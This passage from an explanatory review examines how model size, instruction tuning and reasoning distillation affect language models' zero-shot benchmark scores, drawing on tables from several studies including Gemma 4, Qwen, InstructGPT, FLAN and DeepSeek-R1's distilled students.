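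That conclusion depends partly on the averaging, which counts all seven datasets equally even though one has only 56 questions. On that dataset, Gemma 4 12B scored 92.9% and Gemma 4 31B scored 85.7%, a difference of four questions. Without it, the 31B model's average lead grows from 0.6 points to 1.9. On the largest dataset, with 7,800 questions, the lead is 3.0 points. So accuracy does keep rising with size after 12B, though slowly.

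### Total size is a better predictor than active size

In the table above, the two mixture-of-experts models each have 35 billion parameters but use 3 billion per token. They score close to the dense 27B models and about 10 points above the dense 4B model, so a buyer who judged them by their active parameter count would expect much worse results.

Dai and Fan found the same pattern in more models. For the 53 models with a published active parameter count, the rank correlation with the counting limit was 0.65 for total size and 0.16 for active size. They also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after accounting for a third. These were 0.71 for total size, controlling for active size, and -0.39 for active size, controlling for total size. Among models of equal total size, those with fewer active parameters tended to count slightly further.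 This may well be because sparser models are newer or better trained, since it is hard to see why using fewer parameters would help by itself.

Dai and Fan also left out one model at a time, fitted the trend to the others and used it to predict the missing model's score. Total size accounted for 35% of the variation in this test, and adding active size raised the figure only to 39%.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard hide the effect of size

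A saturated benchmark is a test on which most models score so high that it no longer separates them. Geuter and colleagues ran the same two Gemma 4 models on six standard multiple-choice tests and on their seven decision datasets. The 31B model is 2.6 times as large as the 12B model, but the difference this makes to scores varies greatly from test to test.

| Test | Gemma 4 12B (%) | Gemma 4 31B (%) | Difference |
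|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Seven decision datasets | 87.8 | 88.4 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 93.5 | 96.8 | 3.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 75.3 | 85.9 | 10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 54.8 | 70.3 | 15.5 |
| WinoGrande (deciding what a pronoun refers to) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 15.8 |

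Both models score near the ceiling on SciQ, so the larger one has little room to do better. Size seems not to matter if we compare them only on SciQ, but to matter a great deal if we use only MMLU-Pro.

Very hard tests hide the effect in the same way. Eight of Singh and Vempati's tasks required the exact syntax of the physics software, and 31 of the 42 set-ups passed none of them. A count of passes on those tasks alone would show no difference between most small and medium-sized models. When the model only had to fill in named fields, and ordinary software then wrote the commands, set-ups with under 50 billion parameters went from passing 2 of 125 attempts to 81. The same change raised Llama 3 8B's average on the five matched requests from 0.202 to 0.927, an increase larger than the gap between the best and worst models on the whole benchmark.

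Access to tools can also change the ranking. Sugiura and colleagues found that most errors on the finance exams came from missing knowledge, so they tested the models again with a terminal and web access. All twelve improved, but the trillion-parameter models Kimi K2.6 (74.7%) and Mistral Large 4 (75.1%) now scored lowest. GLM 5.3 Flash, which had been slightly behind both without tools, reached 87.6%. A model that can look things up depends less on the knowledge stored in its parameters, so skill at searching and using the results probably mattered more here.

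### Newer models score higher at the same size

Most of these studies mix models from different years. At the densing law's rate, the best small model of one year matches a model about 12 times its size from the year before. If this holds even roughly, a chart that combines models released two years apart will have a lot of scatter from age. For example, in Singh and Vempati's results, Qwen3 14B, released in April 2025, scored 0.815. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024 with five times as many parameters, scored 0.782 on their workstation and 0.812 through the online service.

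Age can also exaggerate the trend when newer models are larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, scored 59.1% on the finance exams, and its successor Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, scored 79.9%. Fitting a line to scores and sizes counts the whole 20.8-point gain as an effect of size, but K3 is also newer and was trained differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored another 3.5 points higher with no increase in size, so at least some of the progress between versions comes from training. None of the correlations in these studies adjusts for release date.

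This problem affects counting less. Dai and Fan found that the median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest release years in their data, while individual models' limits differed about a hundredfold. Mixing old and new models should therefore add little scatter to Dai and Fan's correlation.

### Pooling families can hide a trend or create one

Pooling means putting models from every family on one chart and fitting a single line. If one family is better than another at every size, the line can make the effect of size look larger or smaller than it is.

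Comparing models from different families can hide a real trend within each family. In Geuter and colleagues' results, accuracy rises with size in both families, from 87.8% for Gemma 4 12B to 88.4% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 82.2% for Qwen3.5 9B to 86.5% for Qwen3.5 27B. But in a comparison of only Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 27B, the smaller model scores higher.

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) found the same statistical effect in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, though they measured similarity to the brain rather than test scores. They compared the internal activity of language models with brain scans of people thinking of creative uses for objects. When they measured this after the models had written their answers, the correlation between size and similarity to the brain was weak across all families but still positive within the Gemma 3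 family, with five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Pooling models from different developers can also create a trend that doesn't exist within any family. Suppose one developer releases models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters that all score 40%, and another releases models with 32, 64 and 128 billion that all score 70%. Size makes no difference within either family, yet the pooled correlation between score and the logarithm of parameter count is 0.95. The second developer's models may score higher just because of better data and post-training.

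One remedy is to subtract each developer's average from its models' figures before calculating the correlation, so that only differences between models from the same developer remain. Dai and Fan did this for a different pair of quantities, a model's counting limit and the longest series of object swaps it could track. Across 22 models the rank correlation was 0.66. It fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models and to 0.24 after subtracting each developer's average. Most of the apparent link came from differences between companies, although 22 models are too few to rule out a link among models from the same company.

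Singh and Vempati found a correlation of 0.74 between size and score, but they pooled all the model families to calculate it, so part of the correlation could reflect which developers make large models. They did average results by family when they measured the effect of answer format, and all 12 families improved.

### Comparing models within one family

Comparing models within a family avoids most of these problems, and the evidence from these comparisons supports a real effect of size. Across the five dense Qwen3.5 models in Geuter and colleagues' table, size and accuracy have a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy rises by an average of 26 points per tenfold increase in size, but nearly all of the gain comes at the smaller sizes. Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 19.2 points, while going from 9 to 27 billion added 4.3.

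Çelebi and Penczynski compared a wider pair from the same Qwen 3.5 family, with 9 and 397 billion parameters. The larger one is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, so it is 44 times as large by total count but less than twice as large by active count. The models classified messages that people had written during economics experiments. In the promise task, they decided whether a message contained a promise. In the other two tasks, which used messages from a voting game and a set of coordination games, they judged how many steps of reasoning about other players a message showed. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and an answer was correct if it matched the label two human annotators had agreed on.

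The table gives scores for the one-line zero-shot prompt, the full codebook, and the codebook plus its solved examples. The last of these is not zero-shot.

| Prompt | Model | Promises (%) | Voting game (%) | Coordination games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 9B | 64.1 | 53.1 | 38.8 |
| One-line description | 397B | 70.5 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Full codebook | 9B | 63.3 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
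| Full codebook | 397B | 66.2 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Codebook and solved examples | 9B | 78.5 | 82.8 | 68.2 |
| Codebook and solved examples | 397B | 86.7 | 83.6 | 77.8 |

With the one-line description, the larger model led by an average of only 2.7 points, and on the voting game it trailed by a statistically significant 3 points. With the full codebook, its average lead grew to 8.4 points. Both models did badly on the reasoning tasks with the one-line description because it doesn't explain the technical idea from game theory that the tasks use. When the prompt included the explanation, the larger model made better use of it. The largest GPT-3 model showed a similar pattern on BoolQ.

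The 8.4-point lead for a 44-fold increase in size is about 5 points per tenfold increase. Trott and colleagues estimated 8, and the small Qwen3.5 models gained 26, so no single slope holds across tasks and size ranges. Solved examples narrowed the gap on the voting game to 0.8 points, but the 9B model stayed 8 to 10 points behind on the other two tasks.

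## How much does instruction tuning change at a fixed size?

Instruction tuning can change a model's zero-shot score by adjusting the values of its parameters without changing their number. Among the small open-weight models that Ganesh and colleagues tested in 2026, tuning raised the average score by 1 to 10 points. Doubling or tripling the size usually added more. Tuning has a much larger effect on tests that accept only an exact answer format, and it lowers the score on some tests.

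### What tuning teaches that zero-shot tests reward

To score on an exact-match test, a model has to treat the prompt as a request, pick one of the listed labels, copy its spelling and then stop. Text prediction doesn't train these behaviors directly. A base model may answer "set alarm" where the list has "alarm_set", and the scoring program marks this as wrong even though the meaning is right.

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) measured how much of the gain from tuning comes from learning the answer format alone. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on many tasks with written instructions, then tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. Before tuning, 27% of its answers on classification tasks were valid labels and 12.8% were correct. After training on one example per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct. But picking a valid label at random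 gets 42.6% on the same tasks. The model had learned to answer with a valid label, but had learned almost nothing about which label was right. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, about 9 points better than random guessing.

Their prompts generally included one or two solved examples, which already show the format, so format might matter even more in a test with no examples.

Kung and Peng also tested models using software that let them write only valid labels. Without this restriction, T0, an early tuned model, scored 34.0%, 10 points behind another model, Tk-Instruct. With it, T0 led 51.3% to 47.1%.

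Format errors can also look like an effect of size. *AuditKIT* (2026) compared tuned models on labeling 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Llama 2 13B scored 0.58 and the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.93. When a program searched the same outputs for a label instead of requiring an exact match, the 13B model became competitive, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one stored set of answers from a single model scored from 54.6% to 90.4% under three rules for extracting the answer.

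Tuning can teach more than format, though. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, gave base models solved examples so that a missed format wouldn't look like missing knowledge. In all three pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model, tested zero-shot, followed the format only slightly better but gave substantially better answers. However, tuning did not significantly predict accuracy on false-belief stories when Trott and colleagues scored models by word probabilities, which required no format.

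### FLAN hurt small models, but later recipes didn't

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large demonstrations of instruction tuning. The Google team started with a base model of 137 billion parameters and rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each. For each type of task they tested, they trained a separate model without any datasets of that type.

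"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also added a list of the allowed answers to the end of each classification prompt, as most zero-shot classification prompts still do. Earlier tests compared the probability of "yes" with that of "no", but a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes.

The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. Tuning helped little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven. This makes sense because text prediction already trains that skill, so an instruction adds nothing.

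The team then repeated the experiment at five sizes. On unseen types of task, tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. If this pattern held generally, tuning would widen the gap between small and large models.

The tuning recipe seems to have been at fault. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a set of tuned T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters. T0 clearly beat its untuned version and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues tuned a single 3-billion-parameter T5 model on several collections of tasks and compared the results with OPT-IML-Max, a much larger tuned model from another developer.

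| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tuning data | Zero-shot MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 3 | Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 |
| T5-XL | 3 | Flan 2021 (the original recipe) | 41.4 |
| T5-XL | 3 | P3++ | 46.1 |
| T5-XL | 3 | Flan 2022 | 50.3 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 30 | its own collection | 46.3 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 175 | its own collection | 49.1 |

The choice of tuning data changed the 3B model's score by almost 15 points, while going from 30 to 175 billion parameters added 2.8 points. The two models also differ in pre-training, so tuning may not fully explain why the small one scored higher. But the four T5 rows share one starting model, so pre-training differences don't affect that comparison.

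Flan 2022 had 1,836 tasks and mixed zero-shot prompts with few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples. Including as few as 5% few-shot prompts raised zero-shot scores. Flan 2022 also reversed tasks, for example by asking the model to write a review with a given sentiment instead of identifying the sentiment of an existing one. Without these reversed tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7.

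### InstructGPT won on preference, not on accuracy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known comparison between tuning and size. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by people. They then had people rank several outputs for each prompt, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

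Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt.

These were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. The results are different on standard zero-shot tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for DROP, which uses an F1 score.

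| Zero-shot test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 56.7 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 52.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 66.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the end of a passage) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| DROP (questions on a passage, often with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |

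The small InstructGPT scored below the large GPT-3 on all of these, and on two more reading comprehension tests. Tuning raised the small model's score by 22 points on film reviews but barely raised it on HellaSwag, another text-completion test. On DROP it lowered the score at both sizes, even though the team had mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning to limit such losses. The preference result is therefore good evidence that tuning makes a model more useful to people who give it instructions, but poor evidence that a 1.3B model can match a 175B one at zero-shot tasks.

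### The 41-model study

Ganesh and colleagues' study of intent classification allows a more direct test with newer models. It covered 41 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Fifteen were base models, 23 were instruction-tuned and three were distilled reasoning models.

The eight zero-shot datasets each had between 7 and 150 labels. CLINC150, Banking77 and SNIPS are standard academic tests, and MASSIVE and MTOP contain requests to voice assistants. The other three, Curekart, Powerplay11 and Sofmattress, contain messages that customers sent to an online supplement shop, a fantasy-cricket site and a mattress shop. Each model answered the first 500 test questions of each academic and voice-assistant dataset, and all 253 to 459 questions of each business dataset. The overall score is the average of six numbers, one for the three academic tests together and one for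 each remaining dataset.

Two details of the set-up probably helped the base models. Nearly every prompt ended with "Label:", so the answer was the natural continuation of the text. The software also cut off the output at the first line break, so a model didn't need to know when to stop. Instruction tuning would probably have helped more if the same questions had been asked as ordinary chat requests.

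The team concluded that below 9 billion parameters, tuning predicts performance better than size does. They noted that tuning raised the score by 0.012 to 0.095 in all six pairs of base and tuned models they considered comparable, and that the tuned Qwen2.5 3B (0.632) beat the Qwen2.5 7B base model (0.600). Their full ranking actually contains seven such pairs, and the tuned model scores higher in all of them, by 0.054 on average.

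The table compares these gains with the gain from moving to the next larger base model. The tuned 1.5B model was evaluated on a different version of one test, so that score is only roughly comparable.

| Models | Parameters (billions) | Base | Tuned | Gain from tuning | Gain from the next size up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.274 | 0.069 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.416 | 0.462 | 0.046 | 0.122 |
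| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.025 | |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 0.059 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.485 | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.012 | |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 | 0.565 | 0.660 | 0.095 | |

In four of the five steps up in size, the tuned smaller model scored below the next larger base model. The exception is the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, which is where the team's headline example comes from. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 raised the base score by 0.395, about four times the largest gain from tuning in the table.

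The tuned 3B model's overall lead over the 7B base model is also weaker than it looks. It comes mostly from the three business datasets, where the 3B model averaged about 0.60 against the 7B model's 0.52. Those datasets make up half of the overall score but only 29% of the questions. The 7B model was ahead on MASSIVE (0.694 to 0.650) and MTOP (0.600 to 0.588).

Instruction tuning didn't help on every dataset. On MASSIVE, it lowered the score in four of the seven pairs, and Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 0.604 to 0.438. On MTOP, no pair got worse, and Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.020 to 0.252.

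### Size and age matter more than tuning in that study

Five of the six best models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across the 40 ranked models, the correlation between overall score and the logarithm of size was 0.65, close to what other studies found for much wider ranges of size.

Much of the scatter comes from the age of the models. GPT-J, BLOOM-7B and Pythia-6.9B, all base models from 2021 to 2023, scored 0.125, 0.192 and 0.130, while the base model Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 0.632. This difference of about 0.5 between untuned models of similar size is five times the largest gain from tuning. Without the five models from the GPT-J, BLOOM and Pythia families, the correlation rises to 0.83. Comparing group averages also overstates the benefit of tuning, because most of the oldest models in the study were base models. The tuned models averaged 0.13 more than the base models, over twice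 the gain in matched pairs.

Size stopped helping near the top of the range. The tuned Qwen2.5 models scored 0.632 with 3 billion parameters and 0.625 with 7 billion, so someone limited to a small computer can choose the 3B version without getting a lower score. It needed 5.8 GB of memory, compared with 14.3 GB for the 7B version.

SNIPS has only seven labels and is saturated, with 32 of the 41 models scoring above 80% on it. BLOOM-7B reached 91.4% and the base Qwen2.5 0.5B 85.2%, although both scored near 0.2 overall. On six of the other seven datasets, no model exceeded 80%.

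The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that ran out of tokens had the lowest overall score, 0.002. In a separate test on airline enquiries, with five solved examples in each prompt, the same model scored 0.858 under the same token limit. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.746. So the examples apparently led the model to answer directly.

### Larger models seem to gain less from tuning

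None of the models in that study had more than 9 billion parameters. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, tuning raised Llama 3 3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 scored 0.4 points higher after tuning according to one grading program and 0.4 lower according to another. InstructGPT's scores on film reviews also showed a large gain for the smallest model and none for the largest. A large base model may already have learned from its training text most of what tuning would teach, but it also has less room to improve on an easy test.

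Munjal and colleagues also reported that base models beat tuned ones on school mathematics problems in the zero-shot setting, by 33 points for Llama 3 70B and 31 for Kimi K2. The comparison is probably not a fair measure of tuning. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem and got credit if any was right. The base models had to begin each attempt with a different word, which forces variety, while the tuned models sampled their attempts normally. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 4 points for Llama and 2 for Kimi.

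In tests without this difference in method, tuned models usually score higher. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared six pairs of base and tuned models, with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 94 tasks. The tuned model matched or outperformed its base version in every pair. On some tasks, the base model scored zero.

### Tuning and size don't guarantee reliability

Instruction-tuned models, including large ones, still handle some formats worse than others. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) varied only the labels on multiple-choice options. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored as high as 84.1%, but its accuracy varied by up to 7.8 points between label formats, more than that of smaller models. Phi-3 models of every size scored near zero on some formats.

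Small changes in a prompt's wording can also matter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed across near-identical versions of a prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary measure and 88.0% on the stricter one, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. When Ganesh and colleagues added typing errors to the MASSIVE questions, three models of the same size, 7 billion parameters, lost 1.3, 11.7 and 25.9 points.

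In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Nature* that larger and more heavily tuned models had become less reliable. As the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner explained to Science Media Centre Spain, they found that such models do better on hard questions but are less dependable on easy ones, and tend to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* quotes Schellaert's view that human supervision won't fix this, because people rely on the models too much and miss the errors. An accuracy score can't show the problem, because a wrong answer and a refusal both count as zero.

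Later work supports part of this. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at declining to answer up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32B model made up answers much more often, as did Llama 3 70B. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that larger models start an answer with better knowledge but get worse faster as they write. This decline should affect long answers a good deal but have little effect when the answer is a single label.

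The models in the 2024 argument changed in both size and tuning, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) kept size fixed by comparing models before and after training to sound warmer. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average over four tests. That increase is as large as most of the gains in Ganesh and colleagues' matched pairs, so what developers tune a model for can matter as much as whether they tune it.

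## How does distillation make small models reason well?

Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to answer directly. Distillation from a reasoning model teaches it to write out its working first, often for thousands of tokens, and on mathematics this can raise scores by tens of points without adding parameters. Among distilled models that one developer trained the same way, larger ones still tend to score higher. But size is a poor guide to which of two models will do better when only one of them reasons at length.

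### How DeepSeek trained its students

The teacher in the best-known case was DeepSeek's R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its solutions grew longer during this training, as it learned to check its steps and try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then produced six smaller models:

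1. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem in a large set, mostly mathematics and programming.
2. Programs checked the results, for example by running code on test cases. Where a simple rule couldn't decide, the older model DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with the known one.
3. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions and dropped those that were hard to read, such as ones that mixed languages. About 600,000 remained.
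4. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, including writing, translation and factual questions.
5. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on the combined set for two or three passes, with the same next-token prediction that developers use in pre-training.

The set has about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3 8B. Producing it cost about $10,000 in computing time, out of $294,000 for the whole R1 project after pre-training. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students, though it expected this to improve them further.

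### Scores by size

DeepSeek's hardest mathematics test for the students was AIME 2024, an American school contest with 30 problems. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right. Every model tried each problem 64 times, and its score is the average share of correct attempts. The table below also gives scores on the easier MATH-500.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested the two smallest of the original Qwen models that DeepSeek started from, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 32B one. The teacher's starting score is its base model's score when reinforcement learning began.

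| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 before (%) | AIME 2024 after (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math student | 1.5 | 11.3 | 28.9 | 51.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math student | 7 | 20.7 | 55.5 | 64.3 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 student | 8 | | 50.4 | | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 | | 69.7 | | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 | 16.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 94.3 |
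| Llama 3.3 student | 70 | | 70.0 | | 94.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 671 | 15.6 | 79.8 | | 97.3 |

Before reasoning training, model size barely predicted AIME scores. The 671B base model did worse than a 7B model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. After training, the correlation between the six students' AIME scores and the logarithm of their size was 0.92, or 0.79 without the 1.5B model.

The 32B student also finished only 1.4 points below its teacher, the intermediate version of R1 that wrote the solutions, which scored 74.0% (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

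Two smaller students beat larger ones on AIME. The 7B Qwen student scored 5.1 points above the 8B Llama student, probably because the Qwen student started from a model specialized in mathematics. The 32B Qwen student scored 2.6 points above the 70B Llama student, a gap of less than one problem out of 30. When DeepSeek instead took each model's most common answer over the 64 attempts, the 70B student led 86.7% to 83.3%. On MATH-500 the top three students were within 0.6 points, so that test is close to saturated.

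Whether a model reasons at length before answering can affect its score more than a large difference in size. DeepSeek-V3, which has as many parameters as R1 but answers without long reasoning, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, well below the 7B student. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the instruction-tuned 72B mathematics model solved 9 of the 30 problems, about as many as the 1.5B student solved on average.

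Much of the students' advantage comes from the extra computation they do when answering. Hu and colleagues' distilled 32B model wrote about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 1,100 for its base model. A test with a tight limit on output length would remove most of this advantage.

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher model. It ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the 32B base model, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. In early experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7B mathematics model worked, but the model reached only 22.3%.

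### Other kinds of distillation

DeepSeek's students learned from text alone. They never received the probabilities that the teacher had given to the tokens it didn't write. An older form of distillation uses those probabilities as the training target. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token *a* a probability p(a), the student gives it q(a), and training lowers

−Σ p(a) × log q(a)

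where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, and happens to write "so". Training on the text pushes the student towards "so" only, while matching probabilities pushes it towards the 60/40 split, so the student learns more from each position. The drawback is that the developer needs the teacher's probabilities and normally a vocabulary that both models share. DeepSeek's teacher and students had different vocabularies, but text works with any pair of models.

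Developers have also used probability matching in pre-training. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report that the method improved the Gemma, Gemini, Minitron and Apple AFM model families, but they also mention a study in which it produced weaker models than ordinary pre-training.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects the mistakes the student makes, whereas training on finished solutions uses only text that a stronger model wrote. Alibaba used on-policy distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models of 2025, after a first round of training on teacher-written text. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports that their teacher was Qwen3-32B.

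Developers still train models on text in 2026. The K2 Team trained its 32B model this way, on over 60 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used.

Busbridge and colleagues also measured how much probability matching can achieve. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. Better teachers produce better students up to a point, beyond which students get worse because they can no longer imitate the teacher well. The team calls this the capacity gap.

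Distillation didn't lower the best loss a student could reach. With enough text, ordinary pre-training reached the same loss, so distillation only gets a small model to its limit sooner. This result doesn't set a limit on reasoning, however, because a student that writes out its steps can use far more computation on each answer.

### Reasoning text compared with direct answers

DeepSeek's before-and-after scores combine the effects of new problems, a stronger model's answers and a new way of answering. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the reasoning text. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered the same 1.3 million general prompts with its reasoning mode on and with it off, and they trained one copy of each Qwen2.5 base model on each set of answers. They tested the students zero-shot, with three other models grading only the final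 answers.

The table gives the lead of the reasoning student over the direct-answer student of the same size, in percentage points.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answer | 4.7 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 1.3 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 21.8 | 14.7 |
| General, open answer | 16.4 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | -6.1 | -0.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.1 |

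On open-answer mathematics, the 3B reasoning student (55.4%) beat the 14B direct-answer student (53.6%), so a comparison that ignores the type of training can easily rank models wrongly. Within each type, size still mattered a great deal. Between 0.5B and 14B, the reasoning students gained about 36 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, compared with about 25 for the direct-answer students.

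The smallest model could also do worse when trained on reasoning text than on direct answers. Boizard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300,000 mathematics prompts instead of the general ones. The 0.5B model trained on reasoning text then scored below the one trained on direct answers on all four kinds of task, including mathematics. At 14B, the model trained on reasoning text led by 14.9 points on open-answer mathematics.

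Reasoning text is 5 to 20 times as long as a direct answer, so training and using a model that produces it takes more computation. When Boizard and colleagues compared reasoning models with larger direct-answer models at equal computation, the larger models were usually as good or better. For example, the 7B direct-answer student roughly matched the 1.5B reasoning student on open-answer mathematics, and its training took 1.6 times less computation. The exceptions were open-answer tasks at 7B and above. Reasoning distillation therefore makes most sense when memory limits the size of the model but the user can wait for longer answers.

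### Large models need very few examples

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 32B base model on 920 problems, all the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, each paired with one solution from R1. They kept the wrong solutions, which made up about 15%. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 27.3% to 50.6%.

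The distilled model used words like "wait" and "alternatively" far more often than the base model or the models trained by reinforcement learning. When Hu and colleagues blocked it from using such words, its score fell but stayed comparable, so it had probably learned more than R1's style.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* used even fewer examples. Training on 29 R1 solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions fell. The 32B model also improved when the researchers trained only a small add-on with 0.03% as many parameters as the model. This suggests that the 32B model could already carry out most of the necessary steps and mainly needed to learn when to use them.

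Small models seem to need to learn more of the skill itself. DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students improved a lot, but they trained on 800,000 samples. The two experiments differ in more than the number of examples, so they don't show how many a 7B model needs.

Longer solutions may also suit larger models better. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026), training on a set of long solutions made an 8B Polish model forget earlier skills but raised an 11B Polish model's score on a Polish reasoning test by 12.3%. The models come from different developers, so the contrasting results may have little to do with size.

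### A model with under a billion parameters

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model with 950 million parameters. They pre-trained it on 4.2 trillion tokens, then tuned it on ordinary instructions and finally on long worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming. It scored 15.5% on AIME, compared with 0.6% for OLMo 2 (1.48 billion parameters) and 0.3% for SmolLM2 (1.7 billion).

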